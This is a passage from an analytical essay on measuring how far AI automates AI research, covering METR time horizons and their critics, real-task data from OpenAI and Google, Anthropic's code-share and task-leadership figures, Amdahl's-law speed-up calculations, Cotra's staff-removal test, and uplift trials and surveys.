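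An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged, but it changes the date on which a model crosses any fixed threshold. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error moves that date by a little over four months in either direction. An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would also distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used stronger people for harder tasks, which would cause this kind of error.

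### Do checkable tasks flatter AI?

Adding tasks would make the estimate more precise but would not show whether the tasks resemble real work. Nathan Witkin thinks they do not. His *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) lists the features that METR itself says make its tasks unlike real ones. A program can score the tasks, nobody else is involved, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. METR rated its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such features. On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result.

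He also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from the HCAST collection. Witkin identified 35 of the HCAST task families METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. He also objects to the human times. For these, METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, by people recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, which rewards working slowly, though it also paid bonuses for speed.

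METR accepts much of this. Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original study, wrote a note on its limitations that METR (2026) published the same month. He had "no idea" whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He was more pessimistic than many critics about checkability, because AI companies train models on tasks that a program can grade, so any test graded that way resembles the training. To avoid overstating real performance, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones the companies build for themselves, which he called hard.

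Kwa defends the trend. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so even large errors in the human times hardly change the slope. This is a good answer to Witkin's complaint about three people per task, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports it, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about realism, because horizons on realistic tasks might grow at a different rate. Kwa concedes that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. He also warns against converting horizons into milestones. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one poorly known number, how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, can move the predicted date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

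Other work at METR shows how far automatic scoring can mislead. In a study summarized in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers reviewed AI-written code changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests, and would have rejected about half of them.

The November update included tasks that could not be scored automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving on such tasks too, but a 27-hour time horizon evidently doesn't apply to them.

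In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research explains why the kind of task matters so much. One of his examples is copying existing software. An AI can write hundreds of tests that compare its copy with the original, run them easily, and keep fixing whatever fails. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests expose them and it recovers, so given enough time it can finish a very large project.

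This requires the AI to be able to check its own progress. METR can score its tasks automatically, but the agent often can't see that score while it works. Greenblatt thinks the difference between METR's tasks and tasks the AI can check itself matters more than the difference between METR's tasks and ones that are hard for anyone to check. As of March 2026, he estimated that horizons on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas were about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. He thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

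His own trials fit this pattern. He gave AI agents two software projects that would take a person years, and they did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. On a difficult AI research problem, where the score was also easy to check but progress needed good ideas, they did a few days to a little over a week of useful work and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

Greenblatt estimates that by March 2026 AI had already passed a one-month time horizon on software tasks that are easy to verify, while the best reading on METR's suite was 12 hours. His figures are one person's estimates, but they suggest that a one-month threshold is incomplete unless it specifies which tasks it covers.

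### Benchmarks against real work at OpenAI and Google

By autumn 2026 two companies had published data on real tasks. OpenAI released its first figures in September and updated them in November, and Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that the benchmarks are badly misleading. He put the 80% time horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, while his projections from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those projections implied.

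OpenAI's own document allows a rough check. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we use 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the task lengths for the two ranges (their midpoints on a logarithmic scale), we can calculate H and b in METR's formula from each month's two success rates. The results are below, with METR's estimates for the best public models at about the same times.

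| | March 2026 | October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, real tasks at OpenAI | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% horizon, real tasks at OpenAI | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 50% horizon, METR's tasks | 12 hours | 27 hours |

The October estimate of 16 minutes agrees with Naam's figure, though partly by luck. He had adjusted his upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and the October estimate extends the curve far below the shortest task in the data. If the 35% had been 33%, the estimate would have been 24 minutes. Still, OpenAI's figures support Naam's main claims that real research tasks give much shorter horizons than benchmarks do and that the 80% horizon seems to have barely moved.

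At 50% success, however, OpenAI's horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's. OpenAI's 50% and 80% horizons diverged because agents improved most on long tasks, which flattened the fitted curve (b fell from 1.0 to about 0.66). Kwa had warned that because only two numbers describe the whole curve, better results on hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon. Some of the stagnation at 80% may therefore come from the method. The gap between the horizons on OpenAI's tasks and METR's also stayed at roughly 12 to 14 times at 50% success, whereas Naam found it widening at 80%. This comparison is only approximate because METR used different tasks for its two estimates.

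Part of the gap comes from whose time is counted. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the area might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers, a job it puts at 2.2 hours could take an outsider as long as 22 hours, close to METR's 27. At 80%, the same adjustment would still leave a gap of about three times. Naam's benchmark figure is also a projection from an index that combines many benchmarks, and METR did not measure it directly.

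Success rates at OpenAI also vary too much between tasks for one number to describe them. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These results suggest that AI isn't simply better at code than at everything else, though code can also be hard to check if the only real test is an expensive experiment on thousands of chips.

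Results also depend on what counts as success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An Automated Coder would have to complete such tasks without that help.

### Choosing which experiments to run

A Superhuman AI Researcher differs from an Automated Coder in research taste, the skill of knowing which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. Even a perfect measure of coding ability would leave this skill out. *TastyBench* describes taste as a multiplier on computing power, because someone who picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, as they often are once coding takes little time, better taste would speed up research when faster coding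 no longer could.

Taste is hard to test because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, where the task is to pick the better one in each pair. It estimates that human researchers agree with the official answers only 77% of the time. A model that scored 80% might have better judgment than most researchers, or it might just share the preferences of the people who supplied the answers.

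METR has tried a test that judges results instead of proposals. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only on budgets below that point. The costs include computing power for experiments, so an agent does worse if it chooses experiments poorly, though also if it codes poorly. METR applied the test to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took them about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

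Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The best, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, an improvement that would have cost people about $3,750 to make. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle be used, but many were not very original. METR considers the human costs very uncertain, and further gains in the contest are unusually hard because people have worked on it for so long. But much of the research at a leading AI company also starts from something skilled people have already optimized.

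In the spring, Greenblatt wrote that AI was probably at least several years away from using expensive experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, and that reaching this point might mean full automation of AI research. That autumn, OpenAI's agents still struggled with research judgment and planning experiments, according to TechRadar.

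## How much of the research AI does: automation shares

We can date the start of a takeoff from when AI does more than some share of AI research, such as half. This share can be lower than what AI is capable of, because a company may leave research to people even when a model could do it. Forecasters already use similar thresholds. Tom Davidson, for example, measures a takeoff from when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could do 100%.

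To calculate a share, someone lists the tasks, gives each a weight w, and records how much of it AI does as a number a between 0 and 1:

AI's share = sum of (w × a) / sum of w

The result depends on which tasks are on the list, how they are weighted, and what it means for AI to "do" one.

### Lines, tasks, hours and value

Suppose a research team's work for a month has three parts. AI writes routine code, while people design the experiments and decide which results go into the next model.

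| Work | Lines of code | Tasks | Hours a person would need | Part of the model's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine code (AI) | 9,000 | 12 | 60 | 20% |
| Designing experiments (people) | 1,000 | 6 | 80 | 30% |
| Choosing what to build in (people) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| AI's share | 90% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The team has passed a 50% threshold if we count lines or tasks, but not if we count hours or value.

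Lines of code are the easiest to count, but a thousand of them may matter less than one changed setting. A count of tasks depends on how finely someone divides the work. If an AI does 12 of 20 tasks, its share is 60%, but splitting each of its tasks in two raises that to 75% without changing the work. Counting hours requires estimating how long a person would have taken to do the AI's work.

We most want to measure value, but nobody can observe it directly. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had raised the value of their work, and a preliminary look at public output suggested that the highest answers were overstated. Value also may not divide into shares. If the new model needed both the code and the decision, removing either would have eliminated the whole improvement, so we could attribute all of it to each one.

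### Anthropic's code share

The best-known automation share is the share of lines of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. On this measure, AI passed every threshold from 5% to 80% in about 15 months.

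Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only code that went into production. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some lines that Claude wrote and because the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they lack one obvious reason to pad the count. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed.

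A bigger problem for dating a takeoff is that authorship doesn't show who was in charge. Claude counts as the code's author whether an engineer dictated every function or described a goal and came back the next day.

### Who leads the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents an index meant to capture this difference, along with figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. The index uses the scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one. (O\*NET is a US database of jobs and the tasks they involve, but its entry for computer researchers is too vague for this purpose.) Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August 2026, which the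 table combines with Epoch AI's scale.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing, occasional help, or real help with parts of a task that a person drives | Under 10% |
| 3, collaborates | Large parts of the task, under close human direction | At least 64% |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
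| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | 0% |

The 64% comes from subtracting the 26% that Claude led from the "more than 90%" at level 3 or above. AI has therefore already passed a threshold of half the work if collaboration is enough, but not yet if it has to lead.

The share that Claude led rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. The jump is so large partly because the share counts only work above a cutoff. If the ratings follow a bell curve whose width stayed the same, the August figures imply that the average piece of work moved up by a little less than one level, which is still a lot for half a year. Many tasks were probably just below the cutoff at level 4, so a moderate improvement moved them all past it. The share cannot keep growing 26-fold every six months, because it cannot exceed 100%.

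Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used an AI model to judge them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that letting AI evaluate AI's work is risky. A judge that reads only written records could also miss an hour a researcher spent thinking on a walk, and so give Claude too much credit. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, says outside verification would require a method shared by several companies and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its own employees. Until those evaluators report, the trend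 in the index deserves more trust than its level, because a constant bias in the judge would distort the trend less.

### From a share to a speed-up

How much faster should research go if AI does 26% of it? Take a project that used to last one unit of time. AI takes over a fraction p of the work and does it s times as fast, so that part now takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

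speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is the general form of Amdahl's law. The last column below gives the limit when s is so large that the automated part takes no time.

| Share automated (p) | Speed-up if s = 5 | Speed-up if s is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 100 |

With s unlimited, the speed-up is 1 / (1 − p), so it depends only on the share of work left for people. Raising p from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed-up by ten, as much as raising it from zero to 90%. The middle column shows how supervision limits the speed-up. If checking the AI's work takes a fifth of the time the work itself used to take, neither s nor the speed-up can exceed 5.

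The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks, shares weighted by time, and no help from AI on the remaining work, none of which holds in practice.

The formula can't measure improvements in the quality of research. If AI makes coding take almost no time, a team may still finish its project on the same date, but with a better answer because it ran ten experiments instead of two.

Weighting an automation share by the wrong quantity can cause large errors in the estimated speed-up. If AI does nine of ten tasks but the tenth takes half the total time, the speed-up is at most 2, while a count of tasks would give a limit of 10. Weighting by staff hours can also mislead, because staff hours leave out the time experiments spend running. If half of a project's duration is spent waiting for experiments, automating 90% of the staff's work removes only 45% of the duration, for a speed-up of about 1.8.

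The third assumption matters most for Anthropic. According to Globaia, which summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up to AI. AI alone would then have sped up research by a factor of about 1.7, well above the 1.35 that the formula gives for the work Claude led. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and AI had two more months to improve after the August index, but the simplest explanation is that Claude also helped with the rest of the work. If the 26% that Claude led took no time and the last 10% got no help, speeding up the 64% in between by a third would bring the total to 1.7. A threshold that counts only the work AI leads would therefore miss much of the acceleration.

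The formula is also sensitive to how much of the process depends on people. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which Greenblatt interprets as about 40-fold. If we set s to each figure and solve for p, human labor makes up 62% of the process under Greenblatt's estimate and 51% under Anthropic's. An 11-point difference in p therefore corresponds to an eightfold difference in the uplift researchers would need.

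### Cotra's staff-removal test

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra defines full automation of AI research with a thought experiment instead of task lists and weights. She counts AI research as fully automated if dismissing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She calls the 25% fairly arbitrary.

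The quantity behind the test is the loss from removing people:

loss = 1 − (progress without the staff / progress with them)

Cotra uses the same quantity to define a series of milestones.

| Milestone | Loss from removing the people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Below 100% for the first time, so AI makes at least some progress alone |
| Parity | Smaller than the loss from removing the AI |
| Full automation | Below 25% |
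| Supremacy | Below zero, so progress speeds up without people |

Cotra gives farming as an example of a field that has not even reached adequacy. Machines do most of the physical work on a modern farm, and without them yields would probably fall by well over 90%. Without people, the tractors would stand still and yields would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because each depends on the other. Calculating an automation share requires dividing the harvest between people and machines, which Cotra's test does not require.

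Testing whether progress would continue without the human researchers captures what people care about better than automation shares do. The test weights each task by how much progress depends on it. If all the other work has to wait for one small human decision, removing the people stops progress, however much of that other work AI does. The test also bears on human control, because a company that can do without its researchers has less reason to listen to them.

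Parity, however, comes late as a mark for the start of takeoff, as do the AI Futures Project's milestones. If METR's figures are right, removing AI from Anthropic in October 2026 would have cut its pace by about 40%. Removing the staff would probably have cut it by nearly 100%, since METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Cotra thought that research run only by agents would likely stop within weeks, though she would not have been shocked to learn that adequacy had already arrived. Anthropic may therefore have doubled its pace while still far from parity.

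The 25% is also relative to the current pace. A company that improves its models at ten times the historical rate would fail the test if losing its staff cut that to 7.4 times, a 26% loss, even though its AI alone would be improving models faster than any human team ever has.

Anyone applying the definition would also need to decide when to measure the loss, whether the agents get the money saved on salaries, and which benchmarks are "relevant". Training runs already planned would continue for weeks after the dismissals, so the loss would look smaller in the first month than in the sixth. The benchmarks chosen could be tests that were already close to saturation.

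### What could stand in for the experiment

No company will dismiss its researchers just to test whether it still needs them. Cotra adds that adequacy in particular would go unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could only just do it. A company could still run smaller tests.

Staff absences are the easiest evidence to collect. If a whole team takes two weeks off and leaves its agents running, the company can compare the team's progress with that of a normal two weeks. But people tend to take leave when there is less work to do, and they leave instructions behind. The comparison therefore shows how long agents can keep working through a queue without new instructions, but not whether they would choose sensible work once the queue was empty.

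A company could also have some teams, ideally chosen at random, work without AI for a few months. This would answer only half of the parity question, the loss from removing AI, and would underestimate that loss because the teams would still be using code, data and ideas that AI had produced for their colleagues. The trials of people, AI and mixed teams that Chan and colleagues propose would also show the loss from removing people, but on tasks much smaller than running a research program.

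The closest substitute is to let agents control a computing budget. The company would give agents, say, 5% of its experimental computing power for three months, with no human direction, and give the same amount to a mixed team of people and agents. Both groups would try to reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed score. If the mixed team cut it by 8% and the agents alone cut it by more than 6%, the agents would have made less than 25% less progress without people, and they would pass Cotra's test on that part of the research.

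Anthropic has already tried something similar on a small scale. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of cumulative work and about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents didn't need human direction when the goal was easy to score, but the trial didn't test whether they could choose the goal, and a three-month budget would have to include that work.

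Companies could already publish a rougher figure, the share of research computing power that goes to AI-led work. Anthropic evidently tracks something like it, because it reported that in one week of July 2026 safety work received 6% of the computing power for AI research overall and 12% of that for AI-driven research. A rising share would show that the company trusts agents with its scarcest resource, but not that they use it as well as people would.

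### The moving denominator

An automation share divides the work AI does by the total amount of work, and AI changes that total too. *Four views of AI automation* distinguishes AI that takes over what people already do from AI that makes new activities possible. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because it doesn't account for this change in what a company works on.

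New work can hold down AI's share of research tasks. For example, a team might have time for 100 equal tasks a year. Each year, AI takes over half of the tasks people are doing, and people fill the freed time with 50 new ones. The figures below show AI's share, counted in three ways.

| What the share covers | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 tasks | 50% | 75% | 88% |
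| All tasks that people or AI now do | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Only tasks people do now or did until this year | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The last row is plausible. People once translated their programs into machine instructions by hand, but few programmers today would list that as one of their tasks. If staff stop counting a task as part of their work soon after AI takes it over, surveys could show AI doing a third of the research every year, even when staff do almost none of their original tasks.

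AI's share can also rise without AI replacing any human work, because AI can take on work that people would not have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so without Claude the company would presumably have left the errors unfixed. Suppose this happened on a team of 20 people who each did a normal month's work. Measured in human working time, Claude contributed 48 months and the people 20, so AI's share was 71% even though the people did as much work as before.

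We can't tell from the share of code AI writes whether people are writing more code than before or less. Anthropic's figures are an example. If the typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% was still 1.6 times what that engineer merged in 2024. If Claude had written 90%, the rest would have been 0.8 times the 2024 total.

Statisticians who track prices have a similar problem, because people stop buying video recorders and start buying phones. They periodically update the basket of goods and link the new series to the old one. A company could do the same with research tasks, publishing AI's share of a fixed list from, say, 2024 next to its share of the current list. If the first share approached 100% while the second stayed at a third, this would show that the work had changed and that people still did most of it.

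The current list would need tasks removed as well as added. Epoch AI points out that human researchers write memos to summarize their findings, but that AI systems with other ways of communicating might never need to. If memo-writing were kept on the list, the index could stay below 100% forever. Epoch AI also says that future AI might advance in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list based on how people work would not capture the takeoff at all.

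## How much more researchers produce: uplift in trials and surveys

Uplift is the ratio of people's output with AI to their output without it. Unlike an automation share, it can be measured without dividing the work between people and AI. But nobody can observe the same person in the same month both with and without AI, so one side of the comparison is always an estimate. People also mean different things by "output".

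### Four answers from one week's work

Suppose a researcher used to finish ten data analyses in a 40-hour week. With AI, the same ten take her 32 hours. She spends the other eight making ten interactive charts, which she would never have attempted by hand because they would have taken her 160 hours. Each chart is worth half as much to her project as an analysis.

| What she measures | Calculation | Uplift |
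|---|---|---|
| Time saved on her old tasks | 40 hours ÷ 32 hours | 1.25 |
| Value of a week's output | 15 analyses' worth ÷ 10 | 1.5 |
| Pieces of work finished | 20 ÷ 10 | 2 |
| Time this week's work would have taken without AI | 200 hours ÷ 40 hours | 5 |

The fivefold figure is so high because it includes 160 hours of work that nobody would have done without AI. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff count such work when they answer surveys. Value is again the most relevant measure and the hardest to observe.

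### METR's 2025 trial

A randomized trial can supply the missing side of the comparison. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the programmers chose tasks from their own to-do lists, split big projects into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. Because the programmers made their estimates before they knew whether AI was allowed, METR could use the estimates to adjust for each task's difficulty.

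The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists outside the study had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning specialists 38%.

The slowdown is out of date as a finding, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. But their mistake about their own speed is still relevant to every survey of uplift. Kwa (2026) attributes part of that mistake to inexperience with AI tools, a problem Anthropic's staff do not have.

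### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who supplied data on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the original programmers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. It cut the new programmers' time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most.

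Some programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Of the participants METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Withholding even a few tasks from a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time needed by 10% on six of them and by 90% on the other four. The average saving is 42%. If the programmer withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps most, the trial will show a saving of only 21%.

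Some participants also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Others ran AI agents on one task while they worked on another, which made their hours hard to record. If a programmer completes three tasks in an hour by running three agents at once, and logs an hour for each task, the threefold gain doesn't show up in the recorded hours.

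METR judged that these selection problems affected a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the error. But the people who refuse to work without AI are probably its heaviest users, who most resemble the staff of an AI company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable. The trial became hard to run because AI had become useful, so the same design will work even worse with better models.

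### From twofold to twelvefold in staff surveys

Nobody has to give up AI to answer a survey. The table lists the main ones from 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Fewer than 20 staff | Gain in productivity | 2 times (range 1.3 to 8) |
| Anthropic, March | 130 staff | Gain in output | About 4 times |
| METR, February to April | 349 technical workers | Value of their work | 1.4 to 2 times |
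| METR, same survey | Same people | Speed | 3 times |
| Anthropic, on its best internal model, October | Staff with access to the model | Gain in productivity | About 12 times |

Anthropic reported the Opus 4.6 results as percentages, ranging from 30% to 700% with a median of 100%, which is a doubling. The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Slack. According to The Indian Express, it was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain for individuals is not a gain for the whole company.

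METR designed its own survey to separate value from speed. It asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should answer "half" to the last question, but the answers were not this consistent. People evidently find it hard to quantify their own uplift, even when the questions are carefully worded.

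The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group. METR tentatively attributes this to its employees knowing about the 2025 trial and correcting for it, though they may have corrected too much.

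METR looked at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. One of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report

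A survey can also make AI look less capable than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found several faults in this survey. The lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so staff who thought the chance was 49% gave the same answer as those who thought it was 1%. The opening line told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether a higher safety level applied. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have prompted people to list the model's weaknesses.

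Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR also thought 16 responses were too few. If 10% of a company's researchers believed a model could do the job, there would be a 19% chance that a random sample of 16 included none of them.

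METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option for chances below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage. These changes would also improve surveys of uplift, although those surveys may be biased in the opposite direction, since people who have just built a new model may be enthusiastic about it.

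### Why uplift is not the pace of progress

Even a perfect measure of uplift would not give the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. A simple model treats progress as a product of the two:

pace of progress = L^a × C^(1 − a)

L is research labor and C is computing power, both as multiples of their earlier levels. The number a, between 0 and 1, is roughly the percentage by which progress speeds up when labor rises by 1%. If computing power stays fixed, C is 1 and the pace is L^a. If a is 0.5, four times the labor doubles the pace, and twelve times the labor multiplies it by about 3.5.

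Unlike Amdahl's law, this model sets no ceiling on the speed-up. Each doubling of labor raises the pace by the same percentage, which is 41% when a is 0.5. The model represents bottlenecks as a low value of a.

Nobody has measured the exponent *a* well. Kwa reports that Ryan Greenblatt has suggested 0.55. Greenblatt separately guessed that five times as much labor would double progress, which implies a value of 0.43. Anthropic's figure of 40 times as much labor implies only 0.19. The table gives the results for each value.

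| Value of a | Pace if uplift is 4 | Pace if uplift is 12 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 40 |
| 0.43 | 1.8 times | 2.9 times | 5 |
| 0.50 | 2 times | 3.5 times | 4 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 3.9 times | 3.5 |

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was still well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, although its staff had just reported a fourfold gain in output. Both statements can be true if a is 0.19, but if a is 0.5, either the staff overestimated their gain or the company underestimated its acceleration.

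In reality, computing power also grows. Kwa calculates that its current growth, a tripling every year, raises research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, the formula would give a pace 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a doubling. This simple model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which would offset some of the extra computing power.

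### What a twelvefold uplift and a doubled pace imply

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold uplift, while METR estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled. The staff may have exaggerated, bottlenecks may have kept most of the gain from speeding up the company, or both.

The formula gives the tradeoff between the two explanations. If AI caused the whole doubling, the true uplift U must satisfy U^a = 2.

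| Value of a | True uplift, if AI doubled the pace | Exaggeration in a report of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 12 | None |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1.2 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 times |

We can't tell from the two figures alone which row is right, and the pace is uncertain as well. If a is 0.5, the top of METR's range, 3 times the historical rate, would imply a ninefold uplift. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord gets only 1.4 times the historical rate from the same test scores, which would imply a twofold uplift with the same a.

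METR's survey provides separate evidence of exaggeration, since people reported a threefold gain in speed but a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in value. If Anthropic's staff were estimating speed and the same ratio applied, their twelvefold gain would shrink to between 6 and 8 times in value. With a at 0.5, that would still give a pace of 2.4 to 2.8 times, so bottlenecks tighter than a = 0.5 implies would have to account for the rest of the discrepancy.

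Timing also explains part of the gap. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's latest internal model finished training in September or October, so it could hardly have contributed to the research behind the models whose scores METR was analyzing. That research was done earlier in the year, when staff were reporting smaller gains. If a is 0.5, the reported gains of 2, 4, 6 and 12 times would give paces of 1.4, 2, 2.4 and 3.5 times. An average near 2 over the year would then be unsurprising, though the surveys differed too much in wording and respondents for this to count as confirmation.

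All three causes probably contribute, and later data could help separate them. If the twelvefold reports are accurate and a is near 0.5, Anthropic's pace should climb well above twice its old rate during 2027. If it stays near twice the old rate, either the reports were too high or a is lower.

### Kwa's estimate from lines of code

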